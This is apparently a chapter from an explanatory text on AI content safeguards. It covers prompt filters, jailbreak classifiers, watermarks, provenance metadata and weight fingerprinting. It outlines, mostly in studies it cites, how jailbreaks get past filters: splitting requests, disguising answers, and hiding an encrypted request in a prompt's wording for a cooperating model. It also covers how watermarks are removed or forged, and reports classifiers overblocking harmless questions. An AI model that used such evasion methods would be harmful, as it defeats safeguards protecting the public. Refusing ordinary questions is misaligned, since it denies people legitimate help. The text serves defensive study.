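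A filter can also compare meanings, at least roughly. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar embeddings. The filter then measures the cosine similarity between the embedding u of the new prompt and the embedding v of a stored harmful one:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the stored prompt's embedding was (3, 4). A new prompt at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, and one at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the filter would flag the first and pass the second.

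An embedding does for text roughly what a perceptual hash does for pictures, and choosing a threshold involves the same tradeoff between misses and wrong flags. Embeddings also tend to capture the topic of a text better than its purpose. If the stored question is about causing a poisoning, a question about treating one may be closer to it than a well-disguised version of the same question.

### A store of known attacks

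Some filters store known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, instead of forbidden topics. People post successful jailbreaks online, and others copy them and change only the request inside. A filter that recognises the surrounding text can therefore block many different requests with one entry.

In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a system built around a store of known jailbreaks. It scores each new prompt by its similarity to the three closest stored jailbreaks. If the prompt passes, the system compares it with summaries of known attack strategies. The system also checks the model's answer, and when this catches an attack that the prompt checks missed, it saves the prompt as a candidate for the store. A version that started without any stored knowledge detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80.0% after processing about 90 attack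 prompts.

In the main test, on a small and weakly protected chatbot, the full system caught 93.9% of attacks. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 72.0%, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 39.6%. The full system caught every prompt built on two well-known fixed templates, as a store of public jailbreaks should. But when another model kept rewriting the attack to suit a particular target, the system caught only 70% to 77%, even with the answer check.

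Judging by the published scores, the system also flagged roughly 1% to 2% of the harmless test prompts. At that rate, a service that received 10 million harmless prompts a day would wrongly refuse 100,000 to 200,000 of them. The rate might have been higher for real users, because a language model wrote the harmless test prompts.

### One meaning, many wordings

If a request has ten important words and each can be any of four alternatives, it can be worded in 4¹⁰ ways, or just over a million. Changing the word order, translating the request or splitting it across several messages adds more. Similarity matching covers many of these variants with one entry, but not all. Matching is harder for text than for pictures because a reworded sentence can keep its meaning without sharing any words with the original, while an altered picture must still look like the original.

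A word list or small classifier may also miss requests that the generator can process, such as those written in a rare language, in a code or as an indirect description. Operators usually make filters much smaller than the model they protect, to keep them fast and cheap to run.

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, sent 84 adversarial prompts to two older OpenAI image generators. DALL·E 2's blocklist-based filter and DALL·E 3's language-model filter disagreed on 19 of them, and each refused some that the other accepted. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain rewording succeeded in 49% to 74% of attempts on four image services, although its headline figure of 74.47% comes from an older open model. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025)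 shows that filters that check text and images separately can also miss pictures in which harmless words and a harmless scene become harmful together. Success rates like these depend on what the researchers think a service should refuse, and they usually measure several safeguards at once, so they can't show how well a word list would work alone.

Disguising a request can make the answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this with two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly without the attacks, but only 32.3% and 49% with them. An attacker who needs a long, accurate answer therefore has fewer usable disguises than the number of possible wordings suggests. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces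 accuracy less.

### Harmless text that word lists block

In March 2024 Microsoft changed the image generator in its Copilot assistant after Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, complained publicly about violent and sexual pictures. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), which cites CNBC, Copilot began to block prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. The first two are what the opposing sides in the American abortion debate call themselves, so the change also stopped people from making an ordinary poster for either side. Other problems that Jones had raised remained, including violent scenes of car crashes.

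Word lists can do similar damage to training data, where it is harder to notice. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. C4's creators had dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. When the researchers sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Some of those pages may still have been offensive, since the list was also meant to catch hateful language.

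The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. A model estimated each page's dialect from its wording, so these labels don't show who wrote the pages. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were also especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be harmless. Most pages in that small sample contained offensive or sexual material, but the filter had also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

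The word list worsened the shortage of African American English in C4 but did not cause most of it. African American English makes up 0.07% of the remaining pages and, judging by the removal rates, made up only about 0.11% before filtering. The paper recommends against using blocklists to filter web text, partly because they also miss hateful writing that contains no listed word.

A user whose harmless prompt is refused can at least see the refusal and try other words, but the author of a page filtered out of the training data will probably never find out. The only sign may be that the model handles that kind of writing badly.

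### Classifiers, rewriting and output checks

A learned classifier scores the whole prompt instead of looking for list entries. It can learn that "kill" is harmless before "a process" without anyone writing a rule, and it can recognise wordings that were not in its training data. Its decisions are harder to explain than a list match.

The best classifiers now recognise most published jailbreaks. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that the ARBITER classifier, trained on a different dataset, caught 96.15% of the jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak collection. On prompts from the same collection, Chang and colleagues measured 87.5% for their own system and 54.0% for Llama Guard 4, though the two studies may have used different selections. The prompts in a published collection are fixed, so these figures may overstate how well the classifiers would catch a persistent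 attacker who adapts to them.

Services can also rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes paraphrasing as a way to remove the structure that some jailbreaks depend on, and also mentions filters that flag statistically unusual text. DALL·E 3 used a language model to make prompts more detailed, and Villa and colleagues found that this also softened harmful ones. Rewriting may let a service answer a borderline request that it would otherwise refuse, but the user may not get what they asked for.

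An output check examines what the model has produced, so it can catch a harmful answer no matter how the user worded the request. But by then the service has already used computing power to generate the answer. If a chatbot shows its answer as it writes, the check must also run continuously, or the user may see the harmful part before the check catches it.

### Training a filter on a few known attacks

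A list of known attacks can also serve as training data. Peng, Michael and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024), using six published types of jailbreak against three language models, each protected by a classifier that checked prompts.

1. The researchers gave the defence a few successful examples of each type of attack, in some tests only one.
2. A language model imitated the examples, making 1,000 attempts per type and applying the same trick to different harmful requests.
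3. The researchers used the imitations, together with harmless prompts, to update the defence in five different ways.
4. They tested each updated defence on new attacks of the same types, and on variants that changed the trick itself.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example of each attack type, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of those types and by 93.6% for the changed variants. If half the attacks in each group had succeeded before, 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed afterwards.

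Pattern rules written by a language model also did well against attacks of the same types, but they lost much more of their effectiveness against the variants, as did a simple classifier based on embeddings. Malware signatures are also less effective against variants.

When the researchers retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

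The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, perhaps partly because the harmless prompts used to retrain and test it came from the same collection of real user conversations.

Someone has to notice an attack before the defence can learn from it. Peng and colleagues assumed that a service can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, for example through a slower review. As with phishing lists, attackers can do harm during that delay. They therefore consider the method better suited to misuse where each success does little damage, and possibly inadequate where a single answer could cause a disaster. They also warn that attackers who know how the method works might design attacks to evade it.

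### Anthropic's classifiers in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed recent results for classifiers in a working service. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. Cunningham and colleagues describe four versions, all designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

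The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or by having the model disguise its answer. The second version uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes both tricks easier to detect. The third saves money by having a small classifier screen everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The fourth screens first with a probe, which is a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already done most of the computation.

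Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version. A weakness counted as serious if it yielded detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Version | Computing cost compared with the first | Serious weaknesses found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
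| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the fourth version were no better than the first, testers would still find at most one serious weakness about 12% of the time in a test of that size. If it were no better than the third, this would happen about half the time.

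In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got the fourth version to answer all eight questions in detail. The paid testers didn't find one for the third version either, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the fourth version is therefore good evidence that such a method is hard to find, but weaker evidence that none exists.

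At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them. That rate is far below the 1% to 2% of harmless prompts that Chang and colleagues' system seems to have flagged, but their system also covered a much wider range of harmful requests.

In June 2026 Anthropic had to respond quickly to a reported attack on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. It had just released the model behind classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests, but Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities anyway. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the attack gave access to little that was new, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks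 the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company gives no figure for variants of the technique, and Peng and colleagues found that retraining worked less well against variants.

Fable 5 also showed that a classifier can overblock as badly as a word list. Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Just after launch, the question "What is protein?" made the service switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test from 93.18% to 55.56%.

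Anthropic could correct much of this by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August update that reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The classifier still blocked professional research in areas such as virology. Anthropic also reports fewer wrong flags for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though more blocking than for the less capable Opus 5.

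A company's security tester and a criminal may make exactly the same request. Anthropic explains in its account of the cybersecurity classifiers that the difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorised it. A user can claim authorisation in a prompt but can't prove it there, so better language understanding in the filter won't settle these cases.

### A proof about filters weaker than the model

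Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no prompt filter much weaker than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's inner workings. This is often realistic, since a filter as large as the model would be expensive.
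- Innocent prompts vary widely, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. Without this condition, a filter could succeed by refusing everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel.

Cryptographers have a well-known candidate for such a puzzle. Its solution is

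f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes, r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. Someone who knows only n and r must square r, square the result, and continue until they have done this t times. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to shorten the exponent. Even if t is a billion, this person needs only a few thousand steps for an n of ordinary size.

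The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. The attacker encrypts the request, using the solution of the puzzle as the key. To anyone who can't solve the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker hides these bits in an innocent prompt. A program that writes innocent prompts makes many random choices, such as whether to write "big" or "large". The attacker uses the hidden bits to make the choices instead. Twenty choices between two equally likely words can carry 20 bits.
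3. The model works out the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, it could also tell the puzzle from random bits, which contradicts the assumption about time-lock puzzles.
5. The filter must accept innocent prompts, so it accepts the attacker's prompts too.

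In practice, the weak point is step 3. The theorem shows that a model with this behaviour can exist, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search the wording of a prompt for hidden puzzles, so it would answer the innocent question and the attacker would gain nothing. The attack needs a model that someone has built or trained to cooperate, or one that has learned to. The proof is therefore more relevant to an organisation running a model it doesn't trust than to one worried about ordinary users. Like Cohen's proofs about virus detectors, it doesn't show how often a real filter makes mistakes.

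The main theorem assumes the filter can't use the model's inner workings, so it doesn't cover a probe like Anthropic's, which does. It also doesn't cover filters that check the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about those, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. It doesn't rule out a filter that recognises plain instructions for making a weapon. A further result covers filters that rewrite prompts, if the hidden message can survive the rewriting.

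Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that seemed artificial have later caused real losses. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The gap in ability between filter and model also exists in practice. The attacks on Anthropic's first version exploited a mild form of it, because the model could reassemble pieces of a request that the prompt classifier had labeled harmless. But those attacks did not depend on an unsolvable puzzle, and a better filter made them harder. After Anthropic began checking prompts and answers together, testers found serious weaknesses of all kinds about half as often.

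## Watermarks as planted signatures

The company that runs a generator can plant a watermark in everything the generator produces. A detector can then recognise a text or picture that nobody has seen or listed before, including the newly generated images that hash lists miss. This works only if whoever runs the generator cooperates.

A watermark shows where an output came from but not whether it is harmful. A birthday card and a fake nude of a classmate can carry the same mark, so a person or a classifier still has to judge the content.

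### Counting favoured words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to mark text through the model's choice of words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The method works like this:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text.
2. The software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest.
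3. It raises the scores of the favoured tokens by a fixed amount and then picks the next token as usual.
4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the division at each position and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the model.

In one of the paper's main examples, the fixed amount multiplies a favoured token's odds by about 7.4. Suppose only two tokens could come next and one is favoured. If they were equally likely before, the favoured one now has an 88% chance. If the other token was 99.9% likely, perhaps because it completes a famous name, the favoured one still appears less than 1% of the time. The watermark therefore comes mostly from places where several words would do, and it rarely changes a word that has to be right.

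People who don't know the key use favoured tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

**z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)**

Here g is the number of favoured tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of favoured tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of random variation.

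If γ = 0.5 and each word counts as one token, a 200-word text with 65% favoured words has a g of 130, where chance predicts 100, and z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Only about 1 human text in 90,000 would score that high. For a 50-word text with the same percentage, z is only 2.1. A detector that flagged texts with that score or higher would wrongly flag about 1 in 60 human texts of this length, so it can't judge them safely.

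Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which gives about 3 false positives per 100,000 texts. At that threshold, their detector recognised 98.4% of roughly 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each, in which an average of 80% of tokens were favoured. Most of the texts it missed were predictable passages, often near-copies of human writing that the model had memorised. If an average of 65% of tokens were favoured, only about 59% of 200-token texts would pass the threshold, because the number of favoured tokens varies from text to text.

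The calculation of the false-positive rate also assumes that each token is independent. A person who repeats one phrase many times may repeat the same favoured pair of tokens, and the detector could wrongly flag the text as watermarked. Counting each pair only once prevents this error.

### The watermark in Claude's text

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) presented it as ready for commercial use. SynthID-Text changes only the step that picks the next word, and its detector, like that of the method above, doesn't need the model.

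SynthID-Text, as Anthropic uses it, leaves each word's overall probability unchanged. Suppose "began" and "started" would fit a sentence equally well. An ordinary generator chooses between them with a random number. A watermarked one calculates that number from a key and the preceding few words, so it picks "began" after some phrases and "started" after others, but each word still appears about half the time. Someone with the key can check whether a text's word choices match it more often than chance would explain.

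Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it added the watermark to some of its Gemini chatbot's responses. It was testing critics' claim that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code on marking AI content, said that quality suffers only in very short texts. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed a minimum length with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

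The mark is sparse in computer code, arithmetic and factual statements, where often only one continuation is correct. It is also unreliable as evidence of authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release could carry the mark after Claude had only tidied it up. Anthropic replied to such concerns that proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detectable. But if Claude translates a person's own essay, the translation will carry a full watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

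### Watermarks in images

Google uses a separate system for images and video. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes its two programs, an encoder that marks a finished picture by slightly altering it and a decoder that later reads the mark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image model. Other methods build the mark into the generator, so every picture comes out marked, but they can't mark existing pictures.

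An image watermark usually carries a string of bits, and a detector counts how many match the expected string, much as a text watermark detector counts words. In an unmarked picture, each bit has about an even chance of matching, so a 256-bit mark would get about 128 matches by chance. If the detector requires at least 167, an unmarked picture will pass less than once in a million tries. A 16-bit mark can't meet that standard, because even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

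The rule for deciding whether a watermark is present can matter more than the watermark itself. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested openly available watermarks for images, audio and video. The built-in detector for one family, TrustMark, reports a mark whenever it can correct the bits it reads into any valid code. When tested on four versions of each unmarked image, it found a mark in at least one version for 5.9% to 15.3% of images, depending on the TrustMark variant. The rate per version was 2.1% to 4.4%, so a platform checking 10 million unmarked images a day would get about 200,000 to 440,000 false alarms. Comparing the same readings with one expected code produced no false matches.

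That second result comes from only 85 images, so it is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.2%. The much lower theoretical rate depends on the bits in unmarked pictures behaving like coin tosses. The readings were consistent with this, but 85 images are too few to prove it.

How many errors a watermark can tolerate depends on what the operator uses it for. With the setting that gave the best overall balance in the benchmark, compression left 98.8% of a mark's bits intact. Every picture still passed the test for an expected code, but all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of pictures. A provider can therefore confirm its own mark despite a few errors. If the bits are a serial number that nobody knows in advance, whoever reads the mark needs every bit to be correct, or an error-correcting code to repair the mistakes.

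### Signed metadata and logs

A provider can also attach a signed note to a file instead of altering its content. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. The note records how the file was made or edited and includes a cryptographic hash of its content. The signature shows who made these claims, and if the note or the content later changes, the signature or hash no longer matches. Claude attaches such notes to the image files it produces.

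A provider can also keep a searchable log of its outputs, or of their fingerprints, and compare a suspicious file with it. This is closer to a known-bad list than a watermark is, but the log records every output immediately, before anyone has judged it, so there is no delay in listing.

| | Watermark | Signed metadata | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | In the words, pixels or sound | In a note attached to the file | In the provider's database |
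| If a website removes the metadata | Usually survives | Lost | Can still match |
| What a match means | The generator probably processed this content | The signer made these claims about this exact file | The file resembles a logged output |
| Who can check | Anyone with the detector and key | Anyone | The provider and those it allows |

Signed metadata provides the most precise information but is the easiest to lose. Some social media sites remove it during upload, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the claims in the metadata are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, describes signatures made on personal computers as much less trustworthy than those made in a data centre, because the computer's owner can tamper with the signing software.

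A log's weakness is its size, because false matches rise with the number of entries, as they do for hash lists. With 10 million items, keeping the expected number of false matches per search to 0.01 or less requires that an unrelated file match any given item no more than once in a billion comparisons. The benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues could not measure a rate that low, and a popular image generator may produce far more than 10 million pictures. Human review of the matches raises the cost, according to Microsoft's report, because the provider must store at least a small copy of each picture as well as its hash. A log also records what users made, which many of them may not want.

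A provider that uses both watermarking and fingerprint matching must log the watermarked version of each image, because adding a watermark can stop an image from matching its original. With one standard fingerprint, 62% of images no longer matched after watermarking, compared with only 0.3% with PDQ.

Microsoft's report listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint, and found that 20 justify high confidence. All 20 require signed metadata, either still attached to the file or recovered from a database using the watermark, and content that exactly matches the signed hash. A watermark can therefore restore confidence when a website has removed the metadata but left the picture unchanged. If the website also recompressed the picture, the watermark may still be readable, but the hash no longer matches and the result falls into the low-confidence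 group. The count of 20 out of 60 does not measure how often each type of result occurs.

### How well marks survive ordinary processing

Kazempourradi and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in October 2026. They work for a company that develops software for tracing where media came from, but the company made none of the methods they tested. In one experiment they watermarked images, audio and video, then altered the copies in dozens of ways, from compression to heavy cropping and collages. They then tried to recognise the altered copies by watermark and by fingerprint. The table shows the best openly licensed fingerprint for each medium.

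| Altered copies recognised | By watermark | By fingerprint | By at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 64% | 92% |

Both methods tended to fail on the most heavily altered images, so together they recognised fewer than the 85% of copies expected if their failures had been independent.

The watermark figures for the three media aren't directly comparable. An audio mark counted only if all 16 bits were correct, while a video mark counted if enough of its 256 bits matched the expected code. The researchers also chose the alterations and gave severe ones the same weight as mild ones, so the 62% doesn't estimate how many marked pictures keep their mark online. In a separate test with milder changes, marks from every image method that met the study's minimum standard survived compression, resizing, blurring and changes in brightness.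 After severe cropping, several methods did no better than guessing, though others kept most of their bits.

A stronger watermark is more visible, and it isn't always more durable. At moderate strength, one video watermark kept all its bits after compression, but at the highest strength tested it kept only 95%, perhaps because compression damaged the stronger pattern and the detector hadn't been trained at that strength. Cost is rarely an obstacle. The cheapest image method that met the standard cost about a quarter of a US cent per 1,000 megapixels.

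### Deliberate removal

None of these watermark tests involved an attacker. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the effect of one who knows the key and changes 200 tokens in a 1,000-token passage made up entirely of favoured tokens. At most 400 tokens would stop being favoured, because each change can also alter whether the next token is favoured. That leaves at least 600 favoured tokens and a z-score of at least 6.3, well above the threshold.

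However, the texts in the experiment started with a high share of favoured tokens, about 80%, or 800 in 1,000. The same attack could reduce these to 400, fewer than chance predicts. An editor who changed 200 tokens without knowing the key would leave about 680, and z would still be around 11. The watermark's security therefore depends heavily on keeping the key secret. Anthropic expects its own watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Microsoft's report concentrates on images, audio and video partly because paraphrasing can defeat every existing text watermark.

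Image and audio watermarks can also be removed. Microsoft's report cites research that removed them almost completely with little loss of quality, and predicts that governments and organised criminals will be able to defeat watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that one class of attack removes invisible watermarks that alter a picture's pixels.

Logs have the same problem. In the October benchmark, attackers who knew how a fingerprint worked were allowed to change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. Every learned fingerprint then failed to match the altered picture to the original in all the tests, and PDQ failed in 22%. These tests used only 100 images per setting.

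An attacker can also learn from the detector's answers. Microsoft's report advises providers to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a more cautious policy for text. The company offers its detector to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to some businesses that have to check their own outputs. Anyone can use its free checker for signed metadata.

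### Forged marks

Someone may want to add a watermark rather than remove one, because a forged mark could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. This would help an offender who claims that real evidence of abuse is fake. According to Microsoft's report, copying a mark from one picture to another is difficult but not impossible. A log of outputs can expose this kind of forgery, because the stored output will look different from the picture in question.

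Forging a match with a log was easy for some fingerprints in the benchmark. With changes of up to 4 steps per colour value, attackers who knew the method made 87% of unrelated images match a chosen entry under one learned fingerprint, and 60% under another. Attacks on PDQ succeeded only 6% of the time, even with changes of up to 16 steps. The learned fingerprints that were best at recognising altered copies were also the easiest to forge.

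A mark can mislead even when it is genuine. If someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real news photograph, the tool will correctly mark the result as altered by AI, but a website that shows only an "AI" label will make the whole scene look invented. Microsoft's report calls this a reversal attack. It recommends showing which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a small version of the original. These details come from the signed metadata, so a watermark alone can't provide them.

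### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but the Act sets no numerical standard. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

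About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* explains that the code is voluntary but the duty behind it is binding. Providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August. Anthropic has added text watermarks to its new models and many older ones, and applies them worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to Europe. According to Axios, OpenAI was still watermarking mainly images and audio in August.

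California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day in August, according to CREATe, a British university research centre. Microsoft's report, which described the law in January while amendments were still under discussion, lists these duties for providers:

- They must put a hidden disclosure in generated or altered media, with details such as the provider's name, the version of the system and the date.
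- They must offer users a visible label.
- They must give the public a free-standing way to detect content from their systems.

Both kinds of disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible. According to Microsoft's report, no current method meets this standard. Having to offer a public detector may make removal easier, since attackers can use it to test their attempts. A provider could reduce that risk by making only its metadata checker public, if that satisfies the law.

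From January 2027, large platforms in California must check what people post for standard provenance data, preserve it where feasible and show it to users. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer a similar disclosure.

### Missing marks and open-weight models

Content without a watermark may still be AI-generated. The generator may not add marks, the text may be too short, or someone may have edited the mark away. The checker may also have the wrong key. For example, Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from another company's model, even if that company uses watermarks too.

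Suppose a collection contains 1,000 generated pictures and 1,000 photographs. If 60% of the generated pictures come from systems that add marks, and 80% of those marks survive, a perfect detector recognises 480. The other 520 have no detectable mark, and neither do the photographs, so 34% of the pictures without a detectable mark are generated. A missing mark therefore lowers the probability that a picture is generated from 50% to 34%, but does not prove that it is a photograph.

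People who want to cause harm are more likely than others to choose a generator that adds no watermark. SynthID-Text works in the step that picks the next word, and SynthID-Image adds its mark after the picture is finished, so both are separate from the model's weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the whole program and can leave out this kind of marking software. A watermark trained into the generator is harder to avoid, but a user who can retrain the weights may be able to remove it.

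For unmarked content, investigators must rely on classifiers that look for traces of AI generation. Microsoft's researchers estimate that their own classifiers could be about 95% accurate on pictures and videos from known generators if nobody tries to fool them. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse, with precision below 70% on difficult test sets. The researchers also warn that people will trust a good detector more, so its remaining errors may do more damage.

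From January 2027, California's law will bar model-hosting sites from knowingly offering a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't affect copies that people have already downloaded. To keep out a model it has removed, a site must also be able to recognise the weights when someone uploads them again under another name.

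## Recognising known model weights

Some models shared on hosting sites are image generators built or tuned to produce abuse images. When a site removes one, it wants to stop anyone from uploading it again. Developers also have a commercial reason to recognise weights, because they want to find stolen copies of their models and copies used in breach of a licence.

A checker can compare an unknown model with a known one by hashing the weight file, by comparing the weights or the activity inside the model, or by sending the model prompts and examining its answers. (Scanning a model file for malicious code is a separate check.)

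In ordinary work, people make many altered copies of a general-purpose model, called the base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. Merging combines the weights of several models. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that contribute little.

### Hashing the weight file

The simplest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash of the file. The checker needs the file and a list of hashes but doesn't have to run the model. Only identical hashes match, so there is no threshold to set. When a new hash goes onto the list, a hosting site can also search the hashes of everything it already hosts.

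But the hash identifies a file, not a model, so saving the same weights in another format breaks the match without changing how the model behaves. Quantization and further training also change the hash. Bianco put file hashes at the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain for the same reason.

### Comparing weights and activations

A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its base model. HuRef, a fingerprint that Zeng and colleagues designed for language models, relies on this. According to *ImF* (2025), it uses the direction of the vector formed by a model's parameters, which stays stable after pretraining.

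Comparing two models weight by weight could easily miss a copy, because different weights can produce the same model. Passing a signal through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3 multiplies it by six, and so do weights of 4 and 1.5. Neurons can also change places without affecting the output. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef therefore compares combinations of weights that stay the same under these changes, and turns them into pictures that people can compare by eye.

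*REEF* (2024) compares activations instead, which are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. The method has four steps:

1. The checker gives both models the same texts and records the activations at a chosen layer.
2. For each model, it subtracts the average activation across all the texts.
3. It makes a table for each model showing how similar the activations are for every pair of texts. The entry K*ᵢⱼ* is the dot product of the first model's activations for texts *i* and *j*, and L*ᵢⱼ* is the same for the second model.
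4. It calculates the similarity of the two tables, a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

**CKA = Σ K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ* / √(Σ K*ᵢⱼ*² × Σ L*ᵢⱼ*²)**

The sums run over all pairs of texts. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose each model has only one activation, measured on three texts, and its values in the original model are (1, 0, −1). A model with (2, 0, −2) scores 1, because the overall scale doesn't matter. A slightly altered copy with (1, 0.5, −1.5) scores 0.89, and a model with (1, −2, 1) scores 0. The models being compared don't need the same number of neurons, because the size of each table depends only on the number of texts.

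For 200 texts, each table has 200 rows and 200 columns. A known-bad list could in principle store that table instead of the model, which would be useful where possessing the model is a crime.

These methods need the weights of the suspect model. A hosting site has them for every upload, but a developer who suspects a rival's online service usually doesn't.

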